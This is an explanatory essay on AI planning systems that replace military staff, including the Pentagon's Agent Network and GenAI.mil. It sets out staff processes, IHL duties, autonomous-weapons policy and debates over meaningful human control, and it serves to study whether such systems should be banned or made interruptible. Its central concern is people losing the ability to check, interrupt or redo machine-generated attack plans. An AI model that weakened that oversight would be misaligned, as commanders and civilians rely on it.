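# Whether AI planning systems that replace military staff should be banned or fitted with interruption safeguards

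## What a military staff does and what AI planning systems take over

A military staff is the body of officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders for a commander. Staffs range from a handful of officers in a battalion to hundreds in the headquarters of a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. Armed forces are starting to give parts of this work to AI planning systems, which produce courses of action, plans or orders for military operations. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission, which the staff prepares for the commander to compare with others.

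The change has started a dispute about human control, the principle that people must have the information, time, understanding and power to decide on the use of force. Some would prohibit systems that replace staff officers. Others would allow them as long as people can interrupt them (halt the current work while leaving the system able to resume) or deactivate them (switch them off or withdraw them from use). Still others think existing law and the commander's responsibility already cover the matter. Knowing what a staff does and which parts of that work software can now do helps in judging between these positions.

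### Why commanders have staffs

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision in war. Intelligence shifts by the hour, the condition of friendly units changes, terrain and supply constrain every option, and higher headquarters keeps sending decisions. Armies therefore divide the work among sections, each of which tracks one part of the situation and gives the commander its judgement. *FM 101-5* (Department of the Army, 1997), a US manual that later doctrine has replaced, gave every section the same basic duties: to inform and advise the commander, keep estimates up to date, make recommendations, prepare plans and orders, and monitor how units carry them out.

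In a US Army division, three groups of planners work on different time horizons. The current operations cell controls the fight in progress, the future operations cell prepares the next one, and the plans cell works on what comes after that. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, illustrates this with the 9th Infantry Division in Normandy. In about ten days in June 1944, the division assembled ashore, passed through another division's lines, crossed a river and attacked a port. Under today's structure, the current operations cell would have run the passage of lines while the future operations cell finished the orders for the river crossing and the plans cell worked on the attacks beyond it.

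The plans cell has only nine permanent posts and the future operations cell only five, in headquarters that can have more than 580. The other officers sit in specialist sections such as intelligence, artillery and supply, and are supposed to lend their expertise to the planners. Harrell reports that in exercises they often stay at their own desks instead.

### From mission to order

The Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP* lists seven steps in the US Army's planning process: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval and orders production.

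Planning begins when a higher headquarters sends a mission. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the division must achieve, by when, with which forces and under which limits. Each section draws on its running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support what comes next. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, says an estimate should contain facts, assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions with recommendations and their risks. Staffs often leave out the conclusions and report only figures, such as a percentage of combat power or a quantity of fuel, so the commander still can't decide. Villanueva and colleagues write that the commander needs the conclusion, though the staff must be able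 to show how it was reached when somebody asks.

The content of an estimate depends on who writes it. The intelligence officer assesses what forces the enemy has, where they are and what they will probably do. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel also perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The logistician calculates whether fuel, ammunition, trucks and bridges can sustain an option, and for how long. The lawyer advises on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. *A Judge Advocate's Guide to Operational Planning* (O'Connor, 2014) describes operations officers bringing lawyers into ad hoc sessions throughout planning, from mission analysis through wargaming to the writing of orders.

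The planners then develop courses of action, each setting out which unit goes where, in what order, and with what support from artillery, aircraft and engineers. In course of action analysis, or wargaming, the staff plays each option through on a map against the enemy's likely responses. This produces a day-by-day table of which unit needs what support on which objective. The future operations cell later refines the table into blocks of two to four hours. Harrell finds that divisions in most exercises skip wargaming and fight from a concept without enough detail to coordinate their units. Gaps are then found late. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls the rehearsal of a night attack in which four companies had to follow the same route. When the commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked what the order of march was, and the senior officers realised they had not set one.

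To compare the options, each staff section judges them by the same criteria and recommends the one it can best support. The commander approves an option, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The staff then writes the order, and the operations officer should review it before it goes out.

Planning continues after a plan is published. Army doctrine treats a plan as "an interim product", and a division in combat repeats the planning steps in shortened form through its daily meetings. One of these meetings is for reviewing where the division is, where it should be and what needs to change. Yet Harrell considers it unrealistic for a plans cell to complete the whole process every day, especially with several courses of action. Commanders who want a higher tempo, meaning faster decisions and action, are therefore limited by how fast their staffs can work. This limit is the main reason AI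 is attractive for planning.

### What AI systems now do

The US Army has tried out generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years (Wilcox and Metcalf, *AI Command and Staff*, 2026). The larger step came in January 2026, when the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, included a project called Agent Network in its AI strategy. The project's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

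The Department of War launched the system in June. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using data and other software) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders within seconds. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America are partners in the project. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Agent Network builds on the Palantir technology that underlies the Maven Smart System, a platform that fuses sensor data and has more than 100,000 users. The office in charge was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports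 that the office's programmes continue.

The announcement also includes an assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This covers the end of the process but not the earlier staff work, including who works out the options, who tests them, and how many are dropped before the commander sees any. Oversight may also be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence security official outside the programme called it a major challenge to keep track of how all the agents across the department perform.

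GenAI.mil is a broader and plainer tool, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, so officers can use them for policy papers or supply paperwork but not for a secret operation plan. That limit may not last, because a senior official announced in September that the department would bring frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. The same official said 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

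In mission analysis, AI is mostly used for search. In June, the department's chief AI office (CDAO, 2026) moved a tool for searching more than 50,000 defence policy documents into GenAI.mil. Richards and Arrington would apply AI first to the running estimate, because large staffs spend so much time turning streams of information into analysis. For courses of action, there is Agent Network, and a trial at Nellis Air Force Base has set a machine against human planners. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes language models in wargames at the Army's Command and General Staff College. For logistics, Transportation Command had AI tools built during the 2026 war with Iran (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

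In another exercise at the staff college, a language model helped the one available officer play a corps headquarters. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes how 61 students played a division staff under that corps and planned a river crossing. The officer came from the Medical Service and had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, so the model filled the gaps. It produced damage reports and enemy updates, and when the scenario put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule, it generated two new intelligence questions about the boundary between the units. By the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. Summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three.

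Weist is enthusiastic but warns of plausible errors, long but shallow products, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In this simulation, the model generated much of the enemy situation itself, so its five-day projections are weak evidence of how well it would predict a real opponent.

### Four degrees of delegation

These uses hand over very different amounts of work. It is useful to separate four degrees:

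1. The system retrieves. It finds the document, map or report, and officers do the analysis. The policy search tool on GenAI.mil works like this.
2. The system drafts. It writes an estimate, a table or part of an order, which an officer checks and completes. Much of the paperwork on GenAI.mil is of this kind.
3. The system recommends. It produces courses of action, perhaps in ranked order, and the commander chooses. Agent Network belongs here, going by the Pentagon's description.
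4. The system plans and issues orders under general supervision. Officers set the aim and the limits and watch the results, but do not approve each order. The Pentagon does not describe Agent Network or GenAI.mil in these terms. The model at the staff college came near it, with students on the receiving end.

The degree of automation depends on how the software is used, since the same language model can search for a regulation or propose a scheme of attack. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, makes a similar argument about Pentagon paperwork. He divides a task into stages, from the first requirement to implementation, and asks where automation fits. He argues that too little automation leaves the process archaic, while too much makes the workforce lose its critical thinking and the agency lose its chain of human accountability.

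Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which inform or advise a human decision but do not themselves apply force. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term somewhat reluctantly, because "support" implies that the tool strengthens the human role, and they find many instances where the tool appears to weaken it.

### When a system replaces a staff

Officers who write about AI planning, such as Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, tend to say that it should enhance human decisions and not replace them. Few people would object, but the statement means nothing until someone defines replacement, which can't be done by counting officers.

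A better definition is based on function. A planning system replaces staff when it takes over a planning function that no human officer still does or could redo in time. A function is a task such as estimating enemy strength, working out fuel needs or testing an option against the enemy's likely response. "In time" means before the commander has to decide, so whether a system replaces staff depends on the tempo of decisions. An officer who can rebuild a supply estimate in six hours is a workable fallback (the people and procedures that take over planning when the system stops) in a headquarters that decides once a day, but not in one that decides every hour.

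A headquarters can keep all its officers and still lose the ability to do staff work itself. The members of an intelligence section might spend their days loading reports into a system and forwarding the estimates it produces, until after a year or two none of them could write an estimate unaided in time for the next decision. The officer at the staff college was already in this position, holding the post while the model supplied the targeting expertise.

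A headquarters might also cut its planners from fourteen to six and still have people do the planning, provided that the six wargame the main options themselves and leave the tables and maps to the software. Richards and Arrington hope for smaller staffs of roughly this sort. Organisation charts are therefore weak evidence of whether software has replaced a staff. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" an entire protection team of AI agents, including network analysts. Whether such a team replaces anybody depends on whether soldiers still do the analysis, or still could.

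The divisions Harrell describes that skip wargaming would lose no staff work if an AI system did it for them, but they would have nobody with enough practice to tell a good machine wargame from a bad one.

### One river crossing, two headquarters

Suppose a division must cross a river within four days and has two possible sites. The northern site has steep banks and a poor road. The southern site has good roads, but enemy artillery can fire on it. The guns get their ammunition from a depot beside a village on the far bank.

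One headquarters has a full staff. Fourteen planners work on the problem for two days with help from the specialist sections. The intelligence officer judges that the guns have about one day's ammunition without the depot. The logistician finds that the northern road cannot carry enough bridging trucks. The lawyer asks who lives in the village, learns that most residents have left, and presses for small guided bombs and a strike at night, when the road past the depot is empty. The planners develop three options: cross in the north and leave the depot alone, cross in the south after striking the depot, or cross in the south while a raiding party blocks the road from the depot to the guns. The roadblock fails in the wargame because the enemy has a second track through the woods. The commander decides to strike the depot at two in the morning and cross in the south the next night.

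The other headquarters has an AI planning system and four officers. Within minutes, the system processes the same reports, generates several hundred plans, discards all but three and ranks those. Its top-ranked plan is the one the full staff took two days to reach, with the same depot, hour, bombs and crossing site. The four officers read it and find no fault, and the commander approves it.

The two orders are identical on paper, but the people around the commander know different things in each case. On the full staff, several officers can explain why the roadblock failed, and several know that the strike depends on the village being nearly empty. In the small headquarters, that knowledge may exist only in the system's records, if the system keeps any.

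Now suppose that families fleeing the fighting move into the village on the evening before the strike. The full staff may see at once that one of the plan's assumptions no longer holds, or the report of the families' arrival may lie unread in a busy section until morning. The system may flag the change in seconds if the report enters its data, but miss it if a patrol passes the news by radio. The small headquarters therefore won't necessarily do worse. It has replaced its staff if its four officers could not rework the plan without the system before two in the morning.

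### Human control and autonomous weapons

In both headquarters a commander approved the strike. Diplomats and lawyers often speak of "meaningful" human control because someone who lacks the time or knowledge to judge a strike can approve it without really controlling it.

A human is "in the loop" when the system must wait for a person's approval before acting, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A commander is in the loop when a system recommends courses of action, and on the loop when it issues orders under the commander's general supervision. Neither term indicates how good the person's judgement is. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the concern that people in the loop become "rubber stamps" when events move fast. They add that several connected systems may feed into a single decision, so one person may have to weigh all their outputs.

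A planning system produces text, maps and timetables. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. At the river, that would be a drone that circles above the depot and picks which truck to hit. When a planning system is used, a commander normally approves the plan and a pilot flies the mission, and an officer may check the latest pictures and call the aircraft back. Each of them can catch a mistake, unless the order goes straight to an autonomous weapon.

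But the planning system has a wider reach than the drone, which selects only the truck to hit. The plan determines whether to strike the depot at all, when to do it, and that thousands of soldiers will then cross the river close to the village. Decisions about moving troops and supplies also affect targeting, through what Nadibaidze and colleagues call a "cascading effect." Once a logistics estimate has ruled out the northern site, the village becomes part of the battle before anyone has discussed a target.

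## What the duty of human control requires, and whether it reaches planning

No treaty on the conduct of war explicitly requires human control. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the law of armed conflict instead requires any means or method of warfare to comply with existing rules. Anyone who thinks the law forbids a machine staff must therefore derive the prohibition from other duties, most of which governments wrote down in 1977 with human officers in mind.

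### The treaty duties on planning and command

The main source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that regulates armed conflict between states. Article 57 comes closest to staff work, because it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete military advantage.

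The full staff at the river crossing did all of this during ordinary planning. The intelligence officer worked to verify the depot as a target. The lawyer's questions about the village led to smaller bombs and a night strike, and the proposal to block the road instead was an attempt to find a less harmful method. Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. That duty would arise the evening the families moved into the village.

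Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only advises. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, set out four tests that the scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes:

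- whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey IHL
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it gives commanders actionable intelligence or merely presents information
- whether its intended use contributes to harm on the battlefield.

A system like Agent Network, which turns intelligence into target options, would probably meet all four, while a fuel calculator would probably fail at least the last.

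Trabucco and Larsen reply that military procurement already involves extensive testing, which can deal with many of Klonowska's concerns. They accept that a system that skips the formal review may get less scrutiny under IHL. This is a large concession, because a reliability test can show that a planner finds depots accurately but not how much weight it gives to a nearby village. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that if a developer retrains a system after its legal review, the state should review it again because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use.

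Even a full review would not protect staff posts. It checks whether using the system would break some other rule, so it can only be as strict as those rules.

Article 82 comes closer to requiring a human in a particular staff job. States must ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. An army that replaced all its lawyers with a language model would struggle to show compliance, because the drafters plainly had people in mind. But the article requires only that advisers be available, so a commander need not consult one before each attack. A single lawyer on call at a higher headquarters might be enough.

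Under the rules on command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent breaches by the people under their control, and suppress and report those that occur. A superior may be liable for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or should have known of it from the information he had, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. If a staff officer ignores a report that a village is full of civilians, both the officer and the commander may have to answer for it. A planning system is not a subordinate with legal duties of its own, so if it drops the same report, only the people who chose, configured or relied on it can be held responsible.

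### Which states the Protocol binds

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, so it bound neither side in their 2026 war. India, Pakistan, Israel and Turkey are not parties either.

Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, still obliges all of them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate attacks and take precautions. But its wording differs from the treaty's. In the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, the main rules on precautions place the duty on "each party to the conflict" rather than on those who plan or decide. The United States, which launched Agent Network, accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions when they plan attacks. Even so, an argument that relies on the treaty's word "plan"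 is weaker against the United States than against, say, Britain.

### From duties on planners to a ban

The simplest legal argument for a ban has four steps:

1. The law gives duties to the people who plan attacks.
2. Those duties need human judgement.
3. A system that replaces a staff removes the human planners.
4. Replacing a staff is therefore unlawful.

The text of Article 57 supports the claim that planners have duties, and at least one government worried about how far down the ranks those duties reached. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that the duties applied only to commanding officers at battalion level and above. It withdrew this reservation in 2005.

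However, a law can impose duties on planners without requiring anyone to have planners, just as a law that obliges cooks to wash their hands does not oblige a canteen to employ cooks. The argument for a ban also needs the premise that some human besides the person who decides must do the planning, and the Protocol contains no such requirement.

Some of the duties do need human judgement. Trabucco and Larsen quote the test that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used in the Galić case: whether a "reasonably well-informed person", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. That standard is meant for people, since no sensor can measure whether destroying a depot is worth the lives of villagers. But armies already use radar, satellites and software to verify what a target is, and few lawyers would call that unlawful.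 A machine may count the trucks and estimate the blast, as long as a person judges whether the harm would be excessive.

In practice, counting is hard to separate from judging. Trabucco and Larsen observe that a decision-support system also frames the military problem and its possible solutions, and so shapes what a commander regards as necessary. In the small headquarters at the river, the system discarded several hundred plans before anyone compared the harm they would do. The commander could judge whether the strike on the depot was excessive, but not whether one of the discarded plans would have spared the village. Yet Article 57 requires precautions in the choice of methods as well as in the final decision.

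Replacing staff with an AI system may not remove the human planners. Four officers and a commander remained in that headquarters, somebody had set the aim and the limits, and the system's developers had chosen how it would rank plans. In her Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco divides the life of an autonomous weapon into design, operational planning and tactical engagement, and finds opportunities for human judgement at every stage. On that view, humans are still planning, but in different roles. But a developer who tuned the ranking two years ago knows nothing about this village, and calling that person one of those who planned the attack stretches the words of Article 57.

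The four-step argument therefore fails as a case against all replacement, but a narrower argument holds. Every attack requires verification, a careful choice of means and a judgement about civilian harm, and the people responsible must be able to ensure that these things happen. If a system has replaced the staff so completely that nobody can ensure this before an attack, the attack is unlawful. This rule prohibits particular attacks, so it would allow the same system in a headquarters with more time or fewer decisions to make.

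### Whether a commander can carry the duty alone

One reply is that the commander holds the duty because the commander decides, regardless of who or what prepared the options. Article 57 applies to those who plan *or* decide, so one human who decides is enough for every duty to have a holder.

Trabucco and Larsen partly agree with this reply. They write that a commander using a decision-support system still evaluates the information and authorises the attack. The law then compares that decision with what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. They trace this standard to the Nuremberg case of General Lothar Rendulic. The judges did not treat the destruction he ordered as criminal, because he had acted on his judgement and on what he knew at the time.

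Commanders have always relied on work they could not check. A division commander does not recount the bridging trucks, and is not at fault if a competent logistician miscounts them in good faith. It would be odd to apply a stricter rule just because the count came from software.

But the reassurance that Trabucco and Larsen offer depends partly on the people who work with the commander. They mention that a whole targeting board often supports the commander, and that human legal advisers still review proportionality and precautions. A system that replaces the staff removes these people. Trabucco and Larsen also hold that a commander must stop using a system as soon as reasonable doubt about its reliability becomes apparent. On a full staff, the doubt may come from an intelligence officer whose own estimate differs from the system's. A commander without a staff might learn of the system's errors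 only from the results of strikes.

Time also limits how carefully a commander can review a strike. A commander who approves one strike a day can read the plan, ask about the village and call a lawyer, but one who approves forty in a twelve-hour day has an average of at most eighteen minutes for each. The law requires what is feasible, which governments generally take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, but it sets no minimum review time. A force could argue that its tempo left no time for a fuller review, but that argument is weak if the force set the tempo itself by buying a faster planning system.

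### Staff work that plans no attack

Even a successful argument from Article 57 would cover only part of a staff's work. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so the detailed duties on attack planners do not apply to plans for moving fuel, relieving a tired battalion or siting a field hospital. Such plans come under a vaguer duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which include troop movements according to the Red Cross's commentary. A ban based on the detailed duties would still let an army replace most of its supply section with AI.

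However, it is hard to say where attack planning starts, because ordinary logistics work, such as the estimate that ruled out the northern site, can lead to a strike. If every estimate that shapes an attack counts as planning, the duties apply to nearly the whole staff. If only the choice of target counts, a system can make most of the decisions behind an attack before the duties apply. Neither the text nor its drafting history clearly defines where planning starts, since in 1977 the same officers produced the estimates and chose the targets.

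### Why rules on autonomous weapons mostly miss planning systems

Governments have discussed human control of machines for more than a decade, but mainly in connection with weapons. The central US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It also requires realistic testing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before fielding. The directive is not a ban. When the current version came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

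The directive does not normally cover planning systems, because the Department of Defense excluded autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A planner inside a missile battery's control system might be an exception, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers functions such as cueing targets to an operator, who then chooses among them. Even then, the weapon would not need the senior officials' approval, because purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

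The 2023 text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the secretary in a letter that a rapid update could put US and allied forces at risk. He asked what the department would do to limit the danger if the revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In November, Blycha and colleagues still found no public evidence of whether the department had issued the update.

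Part of the debate is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update them and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. A sharper definition of a weapon would still leave out systems that write plans, unless the department also widened the directive's scope.

The presidential memorandum itself is broader. It requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, including planning systems, is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". But the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, and its main purpose is to speed up AI adoption. It does not require officers to do the planning.

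The international talks have a similar gap. A group of governmental experts has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Blycha and colleagues cite two of the principles the talks produced in 2019: humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and such systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command. A commander with no human staff could satisfy both principles, since a chain of command consists of the people who give and receive orders.

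The legal news service Jurist reported that the CCW parties met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous technologies. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

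The compromise gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The legal form may make little difference for planning systems, because the mandate concerns autonomous weapons and a plan does not engage a target until someone acts on it.

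### Wider rules on military AI

The UN General Assembly has started another process, whose subject fits planning systems better. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/58 followed a year later, and governments held informal exchanges in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the recent UN discussions as a new forum on the governance of military AI. States can discuss machine staffs directly in this forum, but they cannot ban them there, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations and informal exchanges produce no binding text.

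A national rule can go further. Blycha and colleagues explain that Australia's defence department requires an "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI, who answers for what the system does and decides. Officers must document every transfer of that accountability, and people must be able to trace the system's outputs to its inputs. The policy would therefore apply to a system that writes supply estimates as well as to one that guides a missile. But the Accountable Officer may choose the form of human control. Under this policy, the commander at the river would know who answered for the planning system but might still have nobody who could redo the plan.

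### What makes human control meaningful

These policies all assume that people can tell real control from a formality. The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision. The group proposed three elements, which Trabucco and Larsen reproduce. First, the operator and the attack planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the likely effects and why a system suggested a given object as a target. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

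The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed a stricter standard. It wanted the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. It also called for active thought about the target, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly.

In her Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco criticises each of the three elements from 2013. She argues that the law already requires commanders to gather information about a target, that compulsory human authorisation would cancel much of the benefit of an autonomous weapon, and that accountability matters after an attack but does not change how the system behaves during it. Her objection to authorisation is weaker for planning systems. They save time mostly in preparing options, so a headquarters can keep human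 approval at the end and still work much faster than before.

Her own account gives critics of machine staffs a better argument than the one based on the word "plan". She writes that operational planning receives less attention than other stages, although it is where people decide whether to use an autonomous weapon in a given environment at all. A planner might allow one at sea or in an empty desert but not in a city. If software takes over planning too, the force loses one of the human judgements that were supposed to make the weapon acceptable.

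Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks some readings of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise" because they implicitly require that nobody ever use an autonomous system in a fully autonomous way. In his view, people can control a weapon by fixing its targets, area and other limits beforehand, even if they cannot reach it afterwards. He compares such a weapon to a smart thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. If the thermostat later cools the office and a sick colleague suffers, the owner has neglected a duty, but the thermostat was under control all along.

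Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that a person offloads it to. A drone allowed to attack only trucks at one depot between two and three in the morning could well extend its commander's will. A planning system that works out which depot to strike and when is harder to defend on these grounds, because it helps form the intention that the drone carries out. The defence would be stronger if the commander had set the priorities himself and understood how the system applied them.

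The readings give different verdicts on the small headquarters at the river:

| Reading | Main demand | Applied to the small headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (the campaign group) | Information, a positive human action, accountability | The commander acts and is accountable; the information is adequate only if the system can show why it chose the depot |
| ICRAC | Full awareness, active thought, time to deliberate, a way to abort | Fails if the officers cannot learn of the families' arrival and react before the strike |
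| Department of Defense | "Appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Outside the directive, unless the planner is part of a weapon |
| Wood | Human decisions that fix the limits of what the machine does | Passes for a strike within set limits; doubtful for the choice among several hundred plans |

If ICRAC's "full" awareness means knowing everything that fourteen planners and their specialist sections would know, the condition implicitly rules out replacing a staff. Many fully staffed headquarters would also fail it, since people miss reports too. If full awareness means only what a reasonable commander could know, the condition adds little to Article 57.

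The CCW talks have moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests that some states found the older term too politicised. The new phrase makes agreement easier because each state can decide what a given context demands, which is what supporters and opponents of machine staffs disagree about.

### Nuclear weapons as a ban on one function

Several governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia joined neither statement.

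The word "informing" extends the 2022 pledge beyond the decision itself to the staff work of assessing warning data and drawing up options. A pledge about the decision alone would allow a machine to prepare everything a president sees. For this one function, three nuclear powers accepted that having a human only at the end of the process is not enough.

These pledges are not treaties, and governments can drop them. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance alongside National Security Memorandum-25 that prohibited using AI to remove the human from such actions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and the public text of its replacement contains no equivalent rule. By then Congress had adopted a policy requiring positive human action when the armed forces execute a president's nuclear decision, but the policy does not cover the advice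 that precedes the decision.

The nuclear pledges show that a ban can reserve a function for people without defining AI or counting officers. But nuclear weapons were an easy subject, because only nine states have them and very few officers advise on their use. A similar rule for conventional war would have to list the staff functions that people must keep and apply to every headquarters that plans attacks.

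### What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

No rule now in force specifically forbids an army from replacing its planners. But a commander may not launch an attack without feasible verification, or when he should expect the harm to be excessive, and a high ranking from a planning system does not excuse doing so. If anyone in the small headquarters learned of the families before two in the morning, the commander would have to reconsider the strike, and suspend it if the expected harm had become excessive. These duties bind the United States as well as parties to the Protocol.

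Parties must also keep legal advisers available and review new weapons and methods of warfare. It is unsettled whether a planning system needs such a review, and when a supply estimate becomes part of planning an attack. The hardest open question is how much of a machine's plan a commander must be able to check before approving it. Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible, and what is feasible depends on how many trained people the headquarters still has.

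## The case for prohibiting systems that replace staff

Under existing law, an attack can be unlawful because nobody was able to check it, but an army may still dismiss the staff who could have checked it. Supporters of a prohibition want a rule that applies earlier, when an army decides how to run its headquarters, because a commander who suddenly needs an intelligence officer cannot train one within hours.

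### What the leading critics ask for

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that militaries must design and use AI decision tools only "to support, rather than hinder or replace, human decision-making".

The commander of the small headquarters at the river still decides whether to strike the depot, so having four officers instead of a full staff does not by itself break the ICRC's rule, which protects decisions rather than staff posts. The ICRC's detailed recommendations are harder to satisfy. Users must cross-check a system's output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and must never treat it as the sole basis for a legal assessment. A headquarters that knows about the depot only from its planning system would fail that test. The ICRC also wants armed forces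 to consider slowing down on purpose at some points in planning, to leave time for deliberation. It would completely exclude AI decision support from only a few uses, such as nuclear command and control.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the UN exchanges in June, Human Rights Watch joined the coalition Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had rules ensuring, among other things, that military systems work at a speed and scale their users can follow and that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. The briefing focuses on decisions to use force and mentions logistics and training only as other uses of military AI.

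A ban on replacing staff could cover supply and troop movements, which this moratorium does not. But it would let a full staff take its targets from an AI system as long as the officers could still do the work themselves, which the moratorium would prohibit. Someone who supports the moratorium therefore does not necessarily support a ban on replacing staff, although several arguments about weapons and targeting can be extended to planning.

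### Control at the planning stage

Like the philosopher Wood, some other defenders of autonomous weapons locate human control in the decisions people make before using them. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, took this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They wanted judgements about human control to consider the whole targeting process, which they called "the wider loop", because people form the intention to use lethal force during it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved, and that a commander who sets a mission's limits may achieve more than someone who steps in at the last minute.

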